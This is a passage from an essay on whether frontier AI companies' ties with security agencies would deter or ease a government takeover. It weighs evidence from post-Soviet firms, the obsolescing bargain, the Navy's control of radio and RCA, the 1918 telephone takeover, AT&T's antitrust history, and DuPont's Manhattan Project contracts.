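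Ties could also help a company after a takeover, when the government would need someone to run the work. It would probably prefer a company whose leaders it trusted and whose staff already had clearances. jhallard describes a government choosing between a capable developer that resists its demands and a willing one that has fallen behind. The government could help the willing company catch up by steering chips, electricity and visas for foreign researchers toward it. So even a company that thought a takeover was inevitable would have a reason to seek ties, because they could keep it from losing resources to a more cooperative rival.

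### Whether allies protect property

The best evidence that allies can protect a company from the state comes from a very different setting, Russia and Ukraine between 2000 and 2012. Markus (2015), in *Property, Predation, and Protection*, studied businesses there using more than 150 interviews and a survey of firms. He argues that the most widespread threat to property came from low-level officials whom the countries' rulers could not control. Firms could defend themselves by forming alliances with workers, local communities and foreign investors.

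*Secure Property as a Bottom-Up Process* (Markus 2012) describes the 2007 survey in which 516 firms rated threats to their property from 1 to 4. Firms that gave very significant support to workers and communities rated threats from the state about 0.28 points lower than otherwise similar firms, as did firms with a foreign investor or creditor. Firms also said whether informal payments to officials were an effective defense, which is a rough sign of which firms courted the state. Their answers had no significant relation to the threats they reported.

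These results measure how threatened managers felt, not how many lost their companies. Just over 3 percent of the firms had a foreign investor or creditor, so the result for foreign allies depends on fewer than twenty companies. Foreign investors may also have preferred firms that were already safe.

The case studies show more clearly how alliances work. In 2006 a powerful business group tried to take over Oleyna, a Ukrainian vegetable oil maker, with the help of local prosecutors. A European development bank that had lent Oleyna money held a press conference with the company, and Oleyna's workers wrote to Ukraine's president. The prosecutors dropped their case. In Russia, when a minister pressured the telephone company VimpelCom, its Norwegian investors appealed through Norway's prime minister. VimpelCom recovered its licenses, its tax bill fell to a tenth of the original amount, and the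 minister lost his job.

The oil company Yukos was less fortunate. Its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, gave more than $50 million a year to charity and had powerful friends in Washington, but he had political ambitions that conflicted with Putin's plans. The state imprisoned him and took his 59 percent stake. Markus concludes that a business will probably lose a direct confrontation with the central government, however strong its allies outside the state.

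This evidence only weakly supports seeking ties with security agencies. The allies that helped in Russia and Ukraine were mostly outside the state, so the closest equivalents for an AI company are its customers, employees, investors and cloud providers. A takeover of a leading developer would also probably need the president's approval, which makes it more like the Yukos case than the Oleyna case. American courts give companies more protection than Khodorkovsky had, but ties with the NSA don't provide that protection. The findings apply best to smaller disputes, in which a company asks one part of the government to restrain another.

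### How ties can backfire

Working closely with an agency shows the government how valuable a company is. Officials who have watched the company's model find flaws in a rival's networks may want more control than when they had only seen the model advertised. In the illustrative example, the contract is worth 80 and the cost of a takeover is still 30. If the value of control rose from 100 to 115, a takeover would be worth 85 after the cost, which is more than the contract, so the government would take over the company.

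According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already cite Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as evidence that the US government will not let private values override national security. If China responds by putting its own developers under tighter control, American officials will have a stronger argument for doing the same.

Dependence also makes a refusal more damaging, because it can interrupt operations that an agency has built around the product and suddenly make the contract worth much less to the government. The company may believe it is standing by a principle it stated years earlier, while officials believe it is using their dependence to coerce them.

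The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in power, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers generous terms because it needs the company's money and skill. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, so the government can demand more. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as having become hostages. Vernon later summed up the government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (recalled in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*).

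The evidence for this pattern is strong for mining and oil but weaker elsewhere. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* examined data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that relative bargaining power mattered, but that manufacturers did not inevitably lose it over time. *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* found that a company's level of technology appeared to affect how much of a subsidiary it could own, but that the size of the investment did not seem to matter much.

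An AI company's data centers, like mines, are expensive and hard to move, so a government can use them as leverage against the company. Its models, like the technology in a factory, soon lose value. jhallard expects a model handed over under pressure to fall behind the best commercial ones within three months. A company that keeps producing better models can regain bargaining power with each one, as long as the government wants the next model more than control of the current one.

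Vernon was mainly concerned with foreign companies. In *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that a company under this kind of pressure has a reason to influence the host country's politics by any means it can. They also show that an investment treaty can stop the host government from changing the terms. An American AI company has the same incentive to influence politics in Washington, but no investment treaty protects it from its own government.

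Ties can also make a takeover easier. A company with such ties may already have the cleared staff and secure buildings a government would need to run the work, and officials who have worked with the company for years know which employees to keep. If a copy of the model already runs on government computers, the state could keep using it during a legal fight with the company. The company can limit this risk by keeping its training methods and newest model weights off government networks, though officials may then ask what it is hiding.

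### Staff who can leave

A takeover could also damage what the government wanted to acquire. jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, imagines a government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's objections to some military work. The employees comply, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave over the next month, and the company has to reorganize their teams. Investors become nervous, and the company struggles more to pay for computers it has already ordered. The government eventually rescues the company in exchange for board seats, and ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind.

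The story is a thought experiment, but some of its assumptions are realistic. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many leading researchers are already rich enough to quit. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on enormous salaries, yet jhallard judged that it had not caught up by early 2026. Hiring brilliant individuals does not seem to be enough to recreate a successful team.

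The prison model of Hart and colleagues represents this loss with λ, the share of an innovation's value that the owner cannot obtain without the person who devised it. If that person leaves, a state owner keeps only 1 − λ of the value. If λ were 0.8, again an illustrative figure, the state would get 20 percent of the value of the departing researchers' new ideas.

In the model, a public employee who stays receives λ/2 of the gain from an improvement, while a private owner receives half. An employee who is hard to replace therefore has almost as much reason to innovate as an owner. So scarce knowledge deters a takeover only if the people who have it would leave. A government that could persuade them to stay, with good pay, appeals to patriotism or warnings about a foreign rival, would lose much less from a takeover.

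Years of security work could make a company's employees more likely to stay after a government takeover. People who object to military projects will tend to leave early or never join, while others who are comfortable with government work take their places. That workforce would make the company a better defense supplier and also easier to take over.

Automation could weaken the deterrent further. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives supervise largely automated research. The government has long experience pressuring executives, and an AI system that does research cannot resign in protest. If AI companies automate their own research, the government might gain control much more easily by waiting.

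### Other reasons for seeking ties

AI companies would seek many of these ties even if nobody had proposed taking them over. Defense contracts bring revenue, and some founders and employees want their country's armed forces to have the best technology. Companies also need help with chips, electricity, construction permits and access to foreign markets, as The Cairo Review notes. Good relations with the Pentagon may earn them goodwill elsewhere in the government. A developer may also fear that if it stays away, a rival will become the standard supplier.

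Several chief executives have talked publicly about nationalization, but that doesn't show that fear of it led them to sign any particular contract. If a company built closer ties with security agencies soon after a threat of takeover, that would be some evidence that fear played a part. Even then, the timing would be hard to interpret, because better models increase both the fear of a takeover and the military's demand for AI.

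The agencies a company chooses and the contract terms it accepts would be better evidence of its motive. A company seeking revenue would likely pursue the agencies with the largest budgets and drop work that loses money. One that mainly needs electricity and permits would likely concentrate on energy officials and local regulators. A company worried about a takeover might do unprofitable work for the few offices that would advise the president on that decision. It might also accept a lower price in return for keeping its model weights or having the right to end the contract.

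Competition and fear of takeover should lead to different attitudes toward rivals. A company trying to beat its competitors wants an exclusive contract, while one that fears a takeover has some reason to welcome other suppliers, because an agency with three good models has less need to control any one developer. Other suppliers would also reduce the company's influence, so it might want its customers to depend on it without wanting to be irreplaceable.

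Patriotism is harder to separate from self-protection, because both could lead a company to offer discounted work and frequent briefings. A company acting mainly from patriotism would probably keep its ties after the threat of a takeover had passed, and might accept government control in a real emergency. Comparing frontier developers with ordinary software companies that have no reason to fear nationalization would also help. If both seek defense work equally eagerly, fear of a takeover probably explains little. Board minutes and private messages would be better evidence, but they usually become public only through lawsuits, leaks or the opening of archives decades later.

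## Radio and telephone companies in the United States, 1917 to 1984

During the First World War, the U.S. government took control of the country's radio stations in 1917 and its telephone network in 1918. Historians can read many of the letters, diaries and official orders from both takeovers. The Navy wanted to keep the stations and the postmaster general wanted to keep the telephones, but both were back in private hands by March 1920. AT&T, whose Bell System was by far the largest telephone network, later became an important defense contractor, and the Pentagon tried more than once to protect it from the Justice Department.

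### The Navy's control of radio

The Navy had argued for government control of radio before the United States entered World War I. In December 1916 Representative Joshua Alexander introduced a bill that would have let the Navy take over the entire radio system, but it died in committee, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). The Navy gained control through a 1912 law that allowed the president to close or take over radio stations in wartime. Woodrow Wilson used that law on April 6, 1917, the day the United States went to war with Germany.

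The Navy added more than fifty commercial stations to its own network and closed the others. Amateurs had to certify that they had lowered their antennas and sealed their equipment. Several companies held patents on different parts of the vacuum tube, so none could legally make a good one without the others' permission, and the industry had failed to solve this problem. Franklin D. Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, promised to protect manufacturers from patent claims, which let them use each other's inventions for the rest of the war.

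Ten days after the armistice of November 1918, Alexander introduced a bill to make the Navy's control permanent. Wilson and his Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, supported it. The Navy had few other supporters, because it had offended the large radio companies and the amateurs and was competing with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department for control of the industry. The committee was particularly angry that the Navy had been buying radio companies, and it shelved the bill. Congress then banned further purchases, and one congressman called for Daniels's impeachment. The Navy tried again in July 1919 and met the same opposition.

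### The founding of RCA

While Daniels was losing this fight, his officers were trying to stop General Electric from selling Alexanderson alternators, the best transmitters for radio across oceans, to the British Marconi company. Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 of them, and later another $1 million toward the cost of development, if it could have exclusive use of the invention. Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and naval officers feared that it would soon dominate long-distance radio too (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*).

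On April 4, 1919, Roosevelt asked General Electric to consult the Navy before reaching any agreement. Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, and Stanford Hooper, a Navy radio specialist, met the company's leaders in New York a few days later. They appealed to the directors' patriotism, and the directors voted to end the negotiations with Marconi. Bullard also told Owen Young of General Electric that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. The evidence for Wilson's personal role is thin. No record of Bullard's instructions survives, and nobody investigated until 1929, when Wilson and Bullard were both dead.

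General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no buyer. Young was willing to set up a company to use it, but wanted a government charter that guaranteed a monopoly. Bullard and Hooper agreed to help, and by the end of May the two sides had a draft. Daniels then came home from Europe and would not sign it without consulting the cabinet and Congress. He also repeated that he preferred government ownership.

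General Electric went ahead without the charter. In September it bought the British company's 364,826 shares in American Marconi, the largest radio company in the United States. The British were reluctant to sell, but they believed Congress might outlaw foreign control of American stations. On October 17, General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff.

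The Navy got much of what it wanted from RCA without buying a share. Every director and officer had to be an American citizen, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. The board invited Wilson to choose a naval officer to present the government's views at its meetings, and he approved Bullard, who attended 29 of the 32 meetings. The arrangement resembled a golden share but was weaker, because RCA's charter let the directors decide how far the government could take part.

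The Navy soon discovered that this gave it little control. In January 1920 it asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their patent dispute so that the public could buy vacuum tubes. They reached an agreement in July, and RCA became the only seller. RCA then refused to supply competing radio operators, or shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young that several people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly, and that its staff had begun telling the Navy what equipment it should have. RCA did not relax its policy until April 1922, and then only with conditions.

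The Navy had the most influence over RCA before the company was formed. At that stage, General Electric was hoping for a charter and needed official goodwill, and the threat of legislation helped persuade the British to sell. Once RCA had the patents and the stations, the Navy had little left to offer it or threaten it with. Howeth blames Daniels for failing to support his officers at the crucial moment. Within thirty months, Young was saying that he knew of no government department that could speak with authority about radio.

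American Marconi's good relations with the Navy by the end of the war did not save the company. Around the start of the war in Europe, its general manager, Edward Nally, had asked Hooper why it received so few government orders. Hooper replied that there were "a lot of things about your company we do not like". He objected to its British shareholders and to its habit of trying to sell the Navy equipment that did not meet Navy specifications. The company changed its sales methods and became, in Howeth's judgment, a valuable asset to the government. But it could not change its ownership as easily, and the Navy would not accept a foreign-controlled company in charge of international radio.

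American Marconi's employees fared much better than the company did. Hooper suggested that RCA hire them as a group, and Nally became RCA's first president. Most noticed only a different name on their paychecks. Their good service had earned the Navy's trust, but it could not overcome the objection to American Marconi's ownership.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had called for public ownership of the telegraph and telephone systems since 1913. This was a fairly respectable position, since Britain had nationalized its telephones in 1911 and the United States was by then the only major country with a privately owned system. After the government took over the railroads in December 1917, it became harder to argue that the telegraph and telephone systems should stay private.

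Burleson got his opportunity in July 1918, when telegraph operators were threatening to strike against Western Union, the largest telegraph company. Burleson and the secretaries of war and the Navy, the only witnesses before a House committee, testified that a strike could cripple military communications and that private control might let secrets reach the enemy. The House voted 222 to 4 for a joint resolution that let the president take over the wires whenever he considered it necessary for national security or defense. This power would end when the United States ratified a peace treaty.

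Burleson's supporters had presented the resolution as a precaution for an emergency that might never come, and Wilson had promised to use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union called off its strike at the government's request, but Wilson signed the resolution on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later, effective at the end of the month.

It is unclear whether AT&T tried to stop the government takeover of the telephones. According to company legend, its president, Theodore Vail, told Woodrow Wilson that, having taken the railroads, he might as well take the telephones too. Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, later denied that the company had supported the takeover. He said he had tried to attend the hearings in both houses of Congress and that the committees had turned him away.

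Vail felt powerless when Burleson summoned him to Washington, and many people expected Burleson to dismiss him. Burleson had expected a selfish autocrat like the railroad presidents he knew. Instead, Vail pledged the company's full support for the war and told Burleson to set whatever compensation he liked. Burleson soon regarded him as a friend and a "confidential adviser".

The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so Burleson ordered all the telephone companies' officers and employees to stay in their jobs. He first put the network under a board of himself, two other postal officials and a longtime advocate of nationalization. In December he replaced it with a board of four industry executives, two of them from AT&T. Janson and Yoo describe the takeover as a change in management rather than ownership, but even that seems too strong for AT&T, because most of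 its managers kept their positions.

The contract that Burleson approved on October 5 was generous to AT&T. The government agreed to pay the company's taxes, maintain its equipment and cover its legal liabilities. The contract also preserved the 4.5 percent fee that local Bell companies paid to AT&T, allowed 5.72 percent a year for depreciation and continued the shareholders' dividend of $8 a share. AT&T therefore kept roughly its previous return, while the government took on the risk of losing money.

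Burleson had the same legal authority over Clarence Mackay, the president of the Commercial Cable Company, as over Vail, but he used far more of it against Mackay, who resisted him. Burleson wanted to run the competing undersea telegraph cables as one system, and Mackay refused to combine his cables with Western Union's. In December 1918 Burleson gave Western Union control of the cables. When Mackay's company kept resisting, Burleson removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and put a telephone executive in charge.

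### Higher rates and the return of the wires

Telephone rates rose under government control, although many Americans had expected a government system to be cheaper because it would not need to make a profit. Vail had worried about raising money under government control, but Western Union's president told him, "It's your salvation," and predicted that the government would raise AT&T's rates. Four weeks after the takeover, Burleson introduced a charge of $5 to $15 for connecting a new telephone, which AT&T had long wanted. He reduced it to $3.50 after the armistice. In January 1919 long-distance rates rose by 20 percent, which brought AT&T about $10 million, and in March Burleson approved higher local rates. Together the increases came to about $50 million.

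Regulators in ten states won court orders blocking $16 million of the increases. The Supreme Court overturned the orders by eight votes to one on June 2, 1919, in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota*, holding that the federal war power extended to telephone rates within a state. The victory helped Burleson little, because it gave state regulators another reason to want the system returned to private control.

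The telephone network lost money despite the higher rates. Under the contract the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million to speed the settlement. Another $4 million went to the other companies. Kingsbury told Congress that costs had risen faster than rates. AT&T's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. A private owner would have faced similar costs, so the losses are weak evidence that the government ran the network badly.

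Burleson had also lost the support of organized labor. He believed nobody had the right to strike against the government, and he took a hard line when telephone workers across New England walked out in April 1919. Union leaders decided they would rather bargain with the companies.

Some officials still hoped to keep the wires under government control. In December 1918 the chairman of the House postal committee proposed that the postmaster general negotiate to buy telephone lines. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a document among Wilson's papers, valued the Bell System's physical property at about $1.2 billion and said the main public objection to keeping the companies was the expense of buying them in wartime. It suggested that the government could keep paying annual compensation instead.

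That would not have covered the cost of growth. Each new telephone required about $150 of capital, and AT&T installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919, or roughly $25 million worth. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments have difficulty running industries that need heavy investment and whose technology changes quickly. One year of wartime shortages is a small sample, but a state that took over an AI developer would face the same problem, and computers would cost it much more than telephones did.

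By June 1919, AT&T, the independent telephone companies, state regulators and the unions all wanted government control to end. Representative James Aswell, who had sponsored the takeover, said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates. Wilson signed the law returning the wires to their owners on July 11, and federal control ended at midnight on July 31. The law kept Burleson's rate increases in force for up to four months.

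AT&T came out of the takeover stronger. In the Kingsbury Commitment, a 1913 agreement with the Justice Department, it had accepted limits on buying its competitors. But Burleson thought competition between telephone companies was wasteful. He told them to plan how to combine their systems, and he approved 34 mergers. During the war, AT&T had also supplied engineers and operators for the telephone network that the army's Signal Corps built in France. The historians John and Laborie argue that this project helped to discredit government ownership by making AT&T's management look public-spirited.

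AT&T's cooperation was most useful during the takeover, when Vail's good relations with Burleson helped the company keep its managers and its income. Cooperation had not prevented the takeover, which ended mainly because Congress had limited government control to the war and voters disliked the higher rates.

### Sandia and the settlement of 1956

After 1919 the main threat to AT&T was a break-up. The Justice Department wanted to divide the company and did not want to run it. AT&T's later history is therefore limited evidence about takeovers, because an agency that defends a supplier against a break-up may still want control for itself, as the Navy did in radio.

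In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing company. A few months later President Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, a laboratory in New Mexico that turned nuclear devices into usable weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission admired the way AT&T combined research, manufacturing and operations. Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, pointed out to the commission's chairman that the Justice Department was suing to end that combination. Western Electric still took over the laboratory in November and ran it without profit.

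AT&T presented its work at Sandia as a public service, and the government had requested it. But Leroy Wilson's reply shows that from the beginning the company saw a connection between its weapons work and the lawsuit. Patriotism and a wish for allies in Washington could each explain why it worked for no profit.

Those friends soon helped AT&T. In 1952, during the Korean War, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett asked the Justice Department to postpone the case. In July 1953 his successor, Charles Wilson, sent the attorney general a letter that AT&T had drafted. It said the suit threatened important military work at Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, and asked him to look for a way to remove the danger.

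The Justice Department settled in January 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications, though it could continue to work for the government. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. They found that the settlement produced a lasting increase in innovation in other fields but not in telecommunications, where AT&T remained dominant.

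It is hard to say how much the Pentagon helped AT&T get this outcome. Judge Harold Greene, who heard the next antitrust case against the company, wrote that the 1956 settlement rested "at least partly" on defense considerations (Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*). An attorney general who was already inclined to settle may have used the Pentagon's letter more as a justification than as a reason. The settlement remained controversial, and in 1958 a House antitrust subcommittee held seven days of hearings on it, published as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958).

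### The Pentagon's failure in 1981

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the case was at trial when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. Caspar Weinberger, his secretary of defense, urged the administration to drop it. The Pentagon's argument now concerned the telephone network more than the weapons work. Military commanders relied on AT&T to plan the whole system, keep it running and restore it after a disaster, and they feared that nobody would be responsible for it if several companies each owned a part.

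The Defense Department made this argument in a study for William Baxter, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. It warned that separating local from long-distance service would substantially harm national defense, and it accused the Justice Department of misunderstanding how the network worked. AT&T wanted to use the study as evidence, so Greene held a hearing in August 1981 to find out who had written it.

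Defense officials wrote the study with a great deal of help from AT&T, the defendant. AT&T employees met with them at least three times, gave them a box of materials, and offered opinions on the likely effects of a break-up. They were also the only people outside the government who reviewed the draft. The Defense Department relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical sections, and nobody there seriously checked them. The department consulted no private telecommunications company that favored a break-up. Of the 44 copies of the finished study, one went to AT&T and the rest to government agencies, though the Justice Department did not get its copy until about a week later.

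Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held the same opinion for at least 25 years and would have expressed it without AT&T's help, but he said he would give it less weight than an independent study. He found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct but criticized the defense officials for cooperating directly with the government's opponent in a lawsuit. The Pentagon's close ties to AT&T made it willing to support the company but also made that support less credible. AT&T's involvement was also more open to scrutiny in 1981, when a judge could call the people involved as witnesses, than in 1953, when the company could help to write a letter that went privately to an attorney general.

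Baxter was also much less receptive. His two superiors had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest, so he ran it and reported to the White House. According to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*, he had promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". Federal regulators had already begun to open parts of the industry to competition, and he wanted to separate those parts from the local telephone monopolies. This made a break-up easier to imagine than it had been in 1956.

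AT&T itself eventually decided to settle. By December 1981, Congress was working on legislation that the company feared might be worse than Baxter's terms, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. AT&T and the Justice Department signed an agreement on January 8, 1982. Greene required ten changes, which both sides accepted, and the settlement became final that August. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which it had organized into seven regional groups.

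The Pentagon lost this argument at a time when it badly needed a reliable network. In October 1981, Reagan had said improving military communications was as important as any other part of his plan for strategic weapons. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) reports that the Pentagon planned to spend $18 billion between 1983 and 1988 to make its most critical command communications "foolproof". Bolling, an army colonel, worried about losing the one organization that could provide end-to-end service. He also thought technological change had made more competition inevitable, and that military planners would have to learn to buy from several companies.

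The 1982 settlement mainly removed the local telephone companies from AT&T, which kept its long-distance network, Bell Laboratories and Western Electric. The 1949 suit had threatened Western Electric, the manufacturing company that the Pentagon relied on for weapons work. The 1982 split came from Baxter's theory of competition, since he had proposed it at his first meeting with AT&T's chief negotiator. AT&T continued to run Sandia until 1993.

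## Atomic energy in the United States, 1942 to 1954

In 1949 AT&T began running Sandia, a laboratory owned by the government. The Army had developed this arrangement during the Manhattan Project, when the government owned the plants and materials, and private companies built and operated the plants under contract. Congress made government ownership a legal monopoly in 1946, then allowed private companies back into the field in 1954, with conditions. There was no atomic industry for the government to take over in 1942, although Aschenbrenner and others who expect a government AI project use the Manhattan Project as their precedent.

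### From the universities to the Army

In early 1942 most of the Americans who understood nuclear fission worked in university laboratories. That May, Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, decided that planning for production could not wait any longer. He arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over engineering, procurement and site selection, along with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. That left about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, that scientists had dominated the effort before this change and played a supporting role after it.

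Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, who were working on the first nuclear reactor, were disappointed to learn that a private firm, DuPont, would build and run the reactors that produced plutonium for the bomb. Their position was closer than DuPont's to that of today's AI researchers, because they had the knowledge and the government gave someone else authority over how to use it. The government didn't have to seize anything to do this, since it already paid for their work.

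General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. By the end of the war, he and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion at today's prices. The money paid for plants and towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico, and for research at universities. Much of it went into processes that nobody had tried on an industrial scale. In November 1942 the project's leaders dropped one of four methods for making bomb material, but pursued the other three at once because they couldn't tell which would work.

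Officials established the legal authority for this spending only after the fact. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's chief aide, said in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that "we operated for two years without ever finding out what authority we had". Officials then backdated a delegation of authority to September 1, 1942, and Groves formally approved the contracts worth more than $5 million. Everyone involved wanted the contracts to be valid, so nobody had a reason to challenge them, whereas an unwilling company would have a reason to challenge a government takeover.

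The Army made various kinds of agreements with companies, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released in 1945. The engineering firm Stone and Webster was at first responsible for the whole construction program. By October 1942 the work had become too complicated and scattered for one company, so Groves reassigned the plutonium plants to DuPont. Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium by forcing it, as a gas, through barriers with millions of tiny holes.

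### DuPont's one-dollar fee

DuPont had made explosives since 1802, and it designed and built its own factories. Groves told its executives that no other company could do the job and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. They were reluctant because a nuclear chain reaction was far outside their experience and they were already short of engineers. After reviewing the research, they estimated that regular production might begin in 1945 if every favorable assumption held, but they thought that was unlikely. Groves sent them a letter of intent on December 1, 1942, a day before the Chicago scientists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

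A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract later replaced the letter. The government paid DuPont's costs, owned any patents from the work and protected the company against losses and liabilities. The fixed fee was one dollar. DuPont had supplied 40 percent of the smokeless powder that the Allies used in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". Its leaders feared new accusations of war profiteering and refused any profit, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*.

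In a memoir quoted by the blog Isegoria, Groves recalls that DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no fee of any kind and no patent rights, and that the contract included a payment of one dollar "for purely legal reasons". Bush wrote to President Roosevelt explaining why the government was accepting responsibility for the unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialed the letter, and DuPont received a copy.

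DuPont said it took the Manhattan Project contract out of patriotism, and Hagley's archive guide, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*, presents that as its only motive. The contract suggests that DuPont also considered its reputation and liability, though neither concern is evidence against patriotism. There is no sign that it feared a takeover. Groves wanted its engineers and did not need its nylon factories.

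DuPont used its strong position to insist on complete control of the plutonium work, with the Chicago scientists in a subordinate role. Groves readily agreed, because putting a single company in charge would save him from coordinating university researchers with industry. DuPont then built and ran the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, the largest single construction project of the war. The plant had three reactors, a factory for uranium fuel and two chemical plants to extract the plutonium, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The construction camp could house up to 51,000 people, and the permanent town at Richland could house 17,500.

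The government used its war powers to seize the land of about 1,500 residents at Hanford, giving the owners small settlements and ordering them to leave within 30 to 90 days, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. The Army also shut out the Native American tribes who used the area.

In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford. Groves called this "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and the secretary of war pleaded with Carpenter to stay. Carpenter declined, and General Electric later took over the plant. DuPont could leave because plutonium had never been its business. The government owned the plant, the patents and the material, so it could let the company go.

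The Atomic Energy Commission approached DuPont again in 1950 about new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina, for the hydrogen bomb program. Crawford Greenewalt, by then the company's president, asked for full responsibility for designing, building and initially operating the reactors. He also wanted a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the project. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that he "flatly said" DuPont hadn't wanted the job. The company again worked for its expenses and a token fee, this time a dollar a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. It stayed until 1989.

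DuPont's long record as a weapons supplier made the government more likely to ask for its help. In return for cooperating, the company got good terms and written proof that it had acted at the president's request. Its case is weak evidence on whether government ties protect a company from a takeover, since nobody was trying to take DuPont over.

### What Congress reserved to the state in 1946

After the war the government had to decide who could own the new technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of it to a civilian commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Army and Navy could object to the commission's decisions through a liaison committee and ultimately appeal to the president. The president also had to decide each year how much bomb material the commission would produce.

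The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. A private laboratory that lawfully made some in its research could get compensation and perhaps permission to keep it on the premises, but could not own it. Private companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a license to transfer more than an unimportant quantity once it had left the ground.

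Congress also made the commission the only lawful owner of plants that produced fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private firms could still operate the commission's plants, as they had during the war, but they had to accept frequent inspections, obey its security rules, and get permission to subcontract.

The rules on patents were almost as strict. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and Congress revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Anyone who made a discovery useful for either purpose had to describe it to the commission, generally within 60 days, unless a patent application already described it.

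The secrecy rules went further than the other controls. "Restricted data" covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, until the commission decided that publication was safe. The definition had no exception for ideas developed privately. A person who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Contractors could not give an employee access to the data until the FBI had investigated that employee and the commission had given its approval.

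An owner who lost property under these provisions was entitled to just compensation, as the Constitution requires. The commission set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low received half of it immediately and could sue for the rest. The government could manage these payments in 1946 because few people owned anything in the field that it didn't already have, and Congress was mostly forbidding businesses that did not yet exist.

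The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left civilian uses for later, stating that their effects "cannot now be determined". Before the Atomic Energy Commission could license a commercial use, it had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects, and then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days.

### What the 1954 Act opened to private firms

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission could license reactors for research and medical treatment, and for commercial use once it found that a type of reactor had practical value. Commercial licenses could last up to 40 years and be renewed. The attorney general had to review most proposed commercial licenses for their effect on competition, and no company under foreign ownership or control could receive one.

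A company could own a reactor and sell its electricity, but the government still owned the plutonium or enriched uranium inside and charged commercial users a fee for it. The Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces kept control of nuclear weapons.

Congress also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. A company could now patent a better way to produce nuclear fuel or generate power, although the commission could require it to license an especially important invention to others for a reasonable royalty. The commission normally owned inventions made under its contracts. Much of the information about power generation remained restricted, but the commission now had to review it continuously to see what could be released.

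The Act let the commission take back control if Congress declared war or a national emergency. The commission could then suspend licenses, enter a plant to recover nuclear material, and order the operation of a private reactor, but it had to pay for any damage this caused. A company that built a reactor therefore knew in advance when the government could take control of it. The AI companies have no comparable agreement.

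### Expertise and customers

In 1942 the physicists were in universities and the industrial engineers were in companies such as DuPont, and only the government had a reason to pay to bring them together. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already employ both scientists and engineers. This makes a takeover harder, because the state would depend on staff who are free to resign.

Most Army officers, including Groves's predecessor, knew nothing about nuclear physics, but the government still got what it needed by paying organizations and leaving their people in place. The war also motivated those people, and refugee scientists had been warning since 1939 that Germany might build a bomb first. An AI project begun in peacetime against the staff's wishes would have much less goodwill to draw on.

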